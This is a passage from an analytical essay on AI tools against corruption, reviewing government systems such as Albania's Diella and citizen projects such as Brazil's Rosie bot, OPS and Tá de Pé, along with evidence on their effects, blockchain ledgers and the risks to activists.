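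In November 2026 Rama said that he still wanted a procurement process run entirely through AI, as 24 ore reported in *Rama* (2026). In a video the same month, Diella presented a plan for centralised procurement, according to JavaNews' *Më pak burokraci* (2026), and Rama announced a second assistant called Gjoni. Centralising purchases would leave fewer local officials to bribe, but it would also give more power to whoever controls the central system.

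### Society in the loop

For government use, Köbis and colleagues propose "society in the loop", which they expect to reduce abuse and make the tools more legitimate. But they spend only two sentences on it and don't explain how a government would put it into practice.

At a minimum, people would have to know which tools their government runs and which records it combines. They would also need a say in choices such as the threshold for flagging a case, which programmers can't settle on technical grounds alone. Someone independent would have to inspect the data and code and be able to make the government change the tool or stop using it. Otherwise, the government could consult people and then ignore them. Deciding who takes part would be awkward because the officials under scrutiny also have a stake, and some of them would prefer an ineffective tool.

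A government can refuse all of this. Köbis and colleagues observe that people who profit from their power have little incentive to change the system, so the governments most likely to misuse an AI-ACT are also the least likely to involve the public.

Rights and institutions that don't depend on the government's goodwill seem more promising. In Brazil, the police gave only partial answers, and only after an appeal under the access-to-information law. In Albania, prosecutors charged the heads of AKSHI while the government was still promoting Diella as a success. Both cases needed laws or prosecutors that the government could not simply ignore, but neither required involving the public in designing the software. Where a government also controls the courts and prosecutors, foreign donors and software companies would probably do more good by refusing to help it combine its citizens' private records.

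## Use by citizens, NGOs and journalists

Citizens can use AI tools to put pressure on officials from outside government, without needing rulers to agree to scrutiny. A typical project downloads public records, uses software to flag suspicious entries and publishes the results. Supporters then look into the cases and complain, hoping officials will explain themselves, repay the money or face an investigation.

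Köbis and colleagues write that publishing information has little effect unless someone draws conclusions from it and holds officials to account. AI can clearly help screen the information, but it is less clear that it can make officials answer for their actions, as the history of the Brazilian bot Rosie illustrates.

### Rosie and the expense claims

In 2016 three friends in Brazil started Operação Serenata de Amor (Operation Love Serenade). The name comes from a Brazilian chocolate and is a reference to a Swedish politician who lost her party post for buying a Toblerone and other personal items on an official card. *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption* (Odilla and Veloso, 2024) reports that 1,286 people donated enough to pay a team of eight for three months, and that the team built a bot called Rosie.

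Members of Brazil's lower house can reclaim costs such as meals, fuel and car hire up to a monthly limit. Congress publishes the claims, and the tax authorities publish details of the companies that issued the receipts. Rosie, an AI tool, checks these records for warning signs such as very high amounts and payments to companies with inactive tax registrations. One representative who had claimed R$727 for 13 meals in a single day paid the money back.

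The founders had not planned to name anyone in public. In January 2017, after Rosie had flagged thousands of expenses, volunteers spent five days checking them by hand. They sent the lower house 587 access-to-information requests about 971 claims. The requests overloaded the small reimbursements department, which replied with standard letters telling the group to ask the politicians. The group got 62 answers. It then tried the audit court and the prosecutors, and learned that they would not normally open a case over losses below R$10,000 or R$76,000, depending on the procedure, both far more than the cost of thirteen meals.

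One of the founders then set up a Twitter account for Rosie, breaking the group's rule against naming politicians before they had a chance to explain. The bot posted each politician's name and state with a link to the claim, and asked followers to check it. Some politicians repaid money, and press coverage brought in volunteers. The founders turned to public naming only after the official route had failed, though Köbis and colleagues present it as a strength of the tool.

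The effect of the Rosie bot wore off. It had almost 40,000 followers, but its posts drew few likes, shares or comments. Twitter's rules on automated accounts forced it to stop tagging politicians, which the founders said reduced engagement further. After the project joined the Brazilian branch of Open Knowledge, an organisation that promotes open data, the founders moved on and Rosie was no longer a priority. The bot stopped tweeting on 10 November 2022, six months after Köbis and colleagues published their article, and few followers noticed. It was still inactive in October 2023.

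Odilla and Veloso compare Rosie with Operação Política Supervisionada (OPS), which audits the same expenses but relies much more on people. OPS also has a bot, but volunteers examine receipts and have visited addresses to check whether a company exists. The founder of OPS leaves work for them because he wants citizens to take part. An audit court employee warned OPS that the court would probably shelve a single case, so it collects many before it complains. It also takes the results to national television.

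By its own count, OPS has got politicians to repay more than R$6.22 million, and some of its findings led to convictions. It too has trouble keeping volunteers and an audience. Still, the less automated project seems to have achieved more, though two projects are too few to isolate the effect of automation.

### Getting the data

Köbis and colleagues set two conditions for success. The first is access to data, most of which governments and companies do not release. Even in Brazil, which publishes a lot of data, activists told Odilla and Veloso that they could not reliably check whether a politician and a contractor were related or just shared a name.

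Dozorro in Ukraine also depends on what the state publishes. Transparency International's Ukrainian chapter built it to reveal fraudulent bids, according to *Exploring artificial intelligence for anti-corruption*, from the Norwegian research institute CMI. Dozorro flags risky tenders and shows them to the public. Its data comes from the government's procurement system, ProZorro, so it can't flag a purchase that an agency makes outside that system, and a government that restricted the data would disable much of the tool.

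To reduce this dependence, Köbis and colleagues suggest that citizens donate data about themselves. European law lets people obtain a copy of the data a digital platform holds on them, which they could pass on to an anti-corruption project. Records of people's movements might reveal flaws in a road, which might point to corruption in its construction. An app could also log meetings with officials automatically, much as an existing iPhone shortcut records encounters with the police.

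A bad road is weak evidence of a corrupt contract. Poor design or heavy lorries can ruin a road that an honest firm built, so donated data lack ground truth about corruption, just as official data do. The project that Köbis, Starke and Rahwan cite as similar collects reports of near misses in bicycle traffic, where the rider at least knows what happened.

The privacy risks are also considerable. A person's movements reveal where they sleep, worship and see a doctor, and a log of meetings includes officials who never agreed to take part. Köbis and colleagues want a public debate about which data should be off limits. Their argument about power is another reason for caution, because a campaign group that stores the movements of thousands of supporters holds the kind of record a hostile government would like to seize.

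### Keeping people involved

The other condition is sustained collective action. In Nigeria, truckers and small traders used the Trade Route Incident Mapping System (TRIMS) to report by phone where and when checkpoint officials had demanded bribes. By 2021 its website was gone, and Köbis and colleagues noted in the preprint that reports to India's I Paid a Bribe had fallen sharply. They think people lose interest when reporting has no tangible consequences.

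To keep people taking part, Köbis, Starke and Rahwan propose an AI "dedicated motivator" that sends each person messages based on their past actions. Chatbots could also make it easier to file a report by asking for the important details. Both ideas reduce the effort of taking part, but if people stop because nothing happens to the officials they report, personalized messages won't help for long.

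The main evidence that a bot can mobilise people comes from *Botivist* (Savage, Monroy-Hernandez and Hollerer, 2015). For about eleven days in 2015, its bots looked for people who had just tweeted in Spanish about corruption or impunity, put them into groups of three and asked each group for solutions. Köbis and colleagues report that the bot "achieved a 45% response rate". That figure is the number of replies (423) divided by the number of tweets the bots sent (933), and one person could reply several times. The bots approached 1,128 people in 376 groups, and 175 of those people replied, or about 16%.

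That is still a respectable result for a message that openly comes from a bot. A third of recipients replied to a plain request, but only 8% replied when the same request included a slogan about solidarity. The replies were mostly suggestions and discussion, such as a call for more honesty and transparency. Savage and colleagues did not measure whether anyone took action afterwards or whether corruption fell.

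They also found that the people who replied already used many activist hashtags, whereas those who ignored the bots tweeted more about politicians and the news. Botivist mostly drew replies from people who already cared, which casts some doubt on the hope of Köbis and colleagues that AI could mobilise "previously apathetic citizens".

Two of the article's authors later helped test what such a bot should write. *Designing algorithms against corruption* (Starke, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reports a conjoint survey in which 1,331 participants chose between messages. The messages varied in six features, including the severity of the case, the politician's party and gender, and whether the message expressed anger, so that the researchers could estimate the effect of each. Severe cases increased participants' intention to join collective action. The researchers found no sign that people favoured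 politicians of their own party or gender, though some common design features had opposite effects on different audiences.

The result on severity may help to explain Rosie's trouble. A stream of small expense claims is unlikely to mobilise people, and the Brazilian authorities also decline to pursue small claims. But the survey can't show how many people would act. It is easy to say that one intends to protest, and a participant who reads a few messages in one sitting may react differently from a follower who has seen hundreds.

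### Tests on school construction

Two studies from Brazil measured what happened to public services when citizens monitored them. Neither tested AI, but both bear on whether pressure from citizens works. The first concerns Tá de Pé, an app created by the anti-corruption NGO Transparência Brasil that let anyone photograph a nearby school building site. Independent engineers assessed the reports, and mayors' offices received enquiries about delays.

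*Bottom-up accountability and public service provision* (Freire, Galdino and Mignozzetti, 2020) reports a field experiment in which the app had no effect on school construction and politicians did not respond to individual requests. The app covered most of the steps that Köbis and colleagues call for, since it gathered evidence, had experts check it and presented it to the people in charge. The result is strong evidence against assuming that giving officials information makes them act, at least for this app and this service. It is weaker evidence about corruption, because a school can be late without any corruption or be finished on time by a corrupt contractor.

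Galdino, Mondo and colleagues (2026) studied a more demanding approach to the same problem in *Can Civil Society Organizations Improve Public Service Delivery?* Between 2017 and 2019, Transparência Brasil trained and supported 21 local watchdog groups, which repeatedly visited school and nursery sites and pressed municipal officials about what they found. The researchers compared completion rates in those municipalities with rates elsewhere in the same five states.

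| | Monitored municipalities | Other municipalities |
|---|---|---|
| Projects complete, September 2018 | 35.1% | 59.1% |
| Projects complete, August 2019 | 40.4% | 62.0% |
| Projects complete, October 2023 | 78.7% | 86.5% |

Galdino and colleagues estimate that monitoring raised completion by about 8 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 15. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the experiment. The monitoring was not randomly assigned, and the monitored places were richer and already had organised groups. They also had more unfinished projects, so more room to catch up. Most of the catching up happened after the monitoring project had ended, during a four-year gap in the data that included the pandemic. The researchers acknowledge these problems, and one of them works for the NGO whose project they evaluated.

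Case studies by Galdino and colleagues suggest what the app lacked. In Taubaté, one volunteer kept returning to four building sites and wrote to the local government about missing workers and a leaking roof. All four buildings eventually opened. In Araucária, experts sent by the project judged that expensive retaining walls in the plans for three nurseries were unnecessary, but the municipality rejected their advice and went ahead. The cost of the walls fell by 74% only after the watchdogs took the matter to the federal audit court, which recommended a new design and a new tender. The researchers chose these cases because they were successes, but Araucária shows how much a citizens' group may need an official body with authority.

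They also discuss an experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken on road building in Indonesia, in which government audits reduced corruption more than grassroots participation did. They reply, fairly, that Olken tested open village meetings rather than trained organisations. Even so, the finding is evidence against a simple preference for bottom-up methods. In the preprint, Köbis and colleagues cite the study only to illustrate how much work it takes to dig up a road for inspection.

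The older watchdog groups in Brazil needed little technology. Odilla's *From concerned citizens to civic bots* describes Amarribo, which a group of friends founded in 1999 in a town of 12,000 people. They collected evidence and gave it to the authorities, and several local politicians, including two sitting mayors, lost office and went to prison. The group relied more on telephone calls than on email and had no website until 2004.

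### A public ledger of spending

Köbis and colleagues end with a more ambitious scenario, in which a government records all procurement spending on a blockchain and AI audits it. A blockchain is a list of transactions, grouped into blocks, with identical copies stored on many computers. Each block contains a short code calculated from the contents of the block before it. If someone alters an old payment, the code for that block no longer matches the one stored in the next block. To hide the change, the forger would have to recalculate every later block and get the rest of the network to accept the new version, which is very hard as long as no single party controls most of the network.

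In the scenario, the government pays a small fee to those who run the network's computers, who can include ordinary citizens. AI traces payments from the main contract down through the subcontractors. Officials who deliver what they promised might earn "integrity tokens". Köbis, Starke and Rahwan prefer this open design to a network run by selected institutions, like the one for Georgia's land registry, because the institution in charge could still forge or censor records.

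An open network protects an entry from later tampering, but it doesn't check whether the entry was true in the first place. Suppose a contractor delivers 60 tonnes of cement and an official records 100. Every computer will preserve the figure of 100, and an AI auditor will find that the invoice and payment match. A cash bribe never enters the ledger. The permanent record has some value because the official can't quietly change the figure when an investigator arrives, but someone still has to go and count the cement. The same limit applies to the tokens, because a ledger doesn't show whether a nursery has a working roof.

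Köbis and colleagues expect pseudonyms to protect the privacy of the people in the records, but a program can't detect a conflict of interest unless it can connect a pseudonym to a person.

The scheme also needs a government willing to introduce it and record all its spending honestly, and a government in a corruption trap has little reason to do either. Citizens can guard against officials rewriting published data more simply by saving copies of it, which they can do without permission. Brazil's database of school projects shows only their current status, but Galdino and colleagues could trace the projects' history because Transparência Brasil had saved copies over the years.

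### Risks for the public and for activists

Rosie named politicians on suspicion alone, and a bot with a more active following could set off the kind of denunciation campaign that Köbis and colleagues fear. They also worry about cynicism. Rosie's followers lost interest, but nobody measured whether they had become more cynical or were bored.

Unequal access is easier to document. Digital campaigns need smartphones, internet connections and technical skills. Among 328 OPS volunteers in 2019, about 90% were men and 69% had a university degree. People like these may pursue abuses that others care less about, and a system that learns from reports will detect abuses best where such people live.

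Köbis, Starke and Rahwan add that these tools work best where the press is free. This weakens their article's central contrast. They consider government tools most dangerous where the rule of law is weak, but in such countries citizens are also likely to have less data, fewer independent newspapers to publicise a case and no honest prosecutor to take it up.

Activists who publish the suspicious payments that software finds can also be identified and put in danger, a risk that Köbis and colleagues barely mention. Some of Rosie's creators kept their passports at hand and memorised escape routes in case they had to flee, and OPS members thought the risk greatest for volunteers who investigate corruption in small towns.

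### Funding and language models

Köbis and colleagues fear that the market will favour systems for monitoring citizens over systems that help citizens organise, so they call for funding for research on bottom-up tools. The economic reasoning is sound, since governments and companies can pay far more than campaign groups. But money for maintenance, legal help and people who follow up cases would probably achieve more than another prototype. Rosie's founders beat their initial fundraising target by 30%, yet by July 2021 regular donors covered only 62% of the R$4,500 a month (about US$870) the project needed to keep going. Programmers were easy to find, but some mainly wanted the work on their public profiles.

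The spread of capable language models strengthens this argument. A small group can now use a model to write much of the code that once took a paid team months, read contracts written in ordinary prose and draft complaints. The chatbots and text analysis that Köbis, Starke and Rahwan imagined in 2022 have become fairly cheap to build. Anyone can download DeepSeek, the model that inspectors in Suihua used to search subsidy records, but a local watchdog running it would not have those records.

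Models can also produce information requests far faster than officials can answer them. Rosie's volunteers overwhelmed a department with 587 requests, and a group that sent 50,000 would probably get more standard letters in reply. A model can help a volunteer understand a building contract or prepare for a meeting with the mayor's office. This is closer to what worked in Taubaté, though the volunteer would still have to visit the site.
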